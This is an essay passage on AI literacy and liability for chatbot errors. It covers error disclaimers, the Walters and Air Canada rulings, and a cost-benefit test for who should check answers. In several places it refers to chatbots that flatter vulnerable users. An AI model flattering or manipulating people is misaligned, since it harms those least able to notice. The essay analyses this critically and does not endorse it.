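The order places no duty on developers and invites them to help write the lessons. Chater and Loewenstein warn about this arrangement, in which an industry supports education about its product while the rules stay the same. The lessons may still be good, but a company is unlikely to write a unit on why its chatbot flatters people, so schools should be careful about who writes the part on persuasion. State laws and the courts can still put duties on AI companies, which an education order would not normally do.

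### What a notice does

Most chatbots show a short warning near their answers, such as OpenAI's "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Maitra and colleagues argue that these warnings quietly shift the work of checking answers to users, while the product still presents those answers in a confident and persuasive tone. They also ask why teenagers can freely use AI companion apps if these products mislead people so easily that they need a warning.

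A notice gives the user useful information, and it may also change who bears the loss if she ignores it. People tend to confuse these two effects. A wet-floor sign informs everyone who sees it, but a shop that never mops up can't rely on the sign for ever. Two rulings show that whether a chatbot's notice works as a legal defence depends on the case.

In Georgia, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI. Her reasons included ChatGPT's warnings about errors and the fact that the journalist had soon found the claim to be false. The warnings helped OpenAI, but the journalist had also checked the claim, and nobody had acted on it.

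After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounted fares. It wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after travelling, although its answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The airline argued that he could have read that page, and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

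Under the tribunal's reasoning, linking to a source does not always relieve a company of responsibility. A careful user would have clicked the link, and a lesson in AI literacy would have taught Moffatt to do so. But Air Canada knew its own policy and had the chatbot serve customers to save work, so Moffatt did not have to pay for the error just because he could have caught it.

### A test for dividing responsibility

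These cases suggest asking who can detect an error, how much effort that takes, and who gains from the AI's use. The second question has a long history in accident law, where the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that losses should generally fall on whoever could have avoided them at the lowest cost.

For a user, a check is worth making when its cost $c$ is less than the chance $p$ that the answer is wrong multiplied by the loss $L$ if she acts on it:

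$$c < p \times L$$

If a minute of the tenant's time is worth 30p and a wrong answer would cost her £1,000 in rent, spending a minute checking the lease is worthwhile whenever the chatbot is wrong more than 3 times in 10,000. If she had to pay a solicitor £200 to find out whether a clause was enforceable, checking would be worthwhile only if the chatbot was wrong more than one time in five. A rule telling her to check important information would treat these two questions alike.

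| Case | Who could detect the error | Cost of detecting it | Who gained from the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant and her lease | The tenant | A minute | The tenant and the developer |
| Schwartz's invented decisions | Schwartz | Minutes for each decision | Schwartz's firm and the developer |
| Moffatt's fare | The airline, or Moffatt by reading another page | Low for both | Mostly the airline |
| Cancer that an AI failed to mark | The radiologist, with difficulty | A slow second reading | The hospital and its patients |
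| Applicant ranked last by a hiring program | The employer or the developer | High for the applicant, who can't see the ranking | The employer |
| Chatbot that flatters a vulnerable user | The developer, across many conversations | Very high for the user | The developer |

Schwartz was clearly responsible, because he could easily have detected the error, was being paid for the work and had a professional duty. Maitra and colleagues object strongly to blaming users, but accept that courts were right to penalise lawyers like him. The flattering chatbot is at the other extreme, because its user may be the person least able to notice what is happening, and, as Jutla's letter suggests, a course on language models would do little to change that.

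The person who can most easily catch a mistake may not be the one who gains from using the AI. Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's answer with a click, in a few seconds. In such cases, who gains matters more, because a company that profits from replacing its staff with a chatbot should not make customers pay for its mistakes. The missed cancer is the hardest case. Only the radiologist could have caught it, but her employer decides how many scans she reads in an hour, so the hospital should share the blame unless it has given her time for a second look.

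Shares of responsibility also need not add up to 100%. Chater and Loewenstein cite research showing that people treat them as if they did, so that blaming one party more means blaming another less. Courts often don't, and can hold two companies each liable for the whole of a loss that both caused. The tenant should have opened the drawer, but that need not make the developer less responsible for failing to make the chatbot ask what the lease said.

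The division of responsibility will also change as the systems do. If chatbots make fewer mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to spot, users will have to put more effort into checking and will find fewer errors. It may then be unreasonable to expect them to catch errors they could fairly have been expected to catch in 2024, and more of the responsibility would fall on developers.
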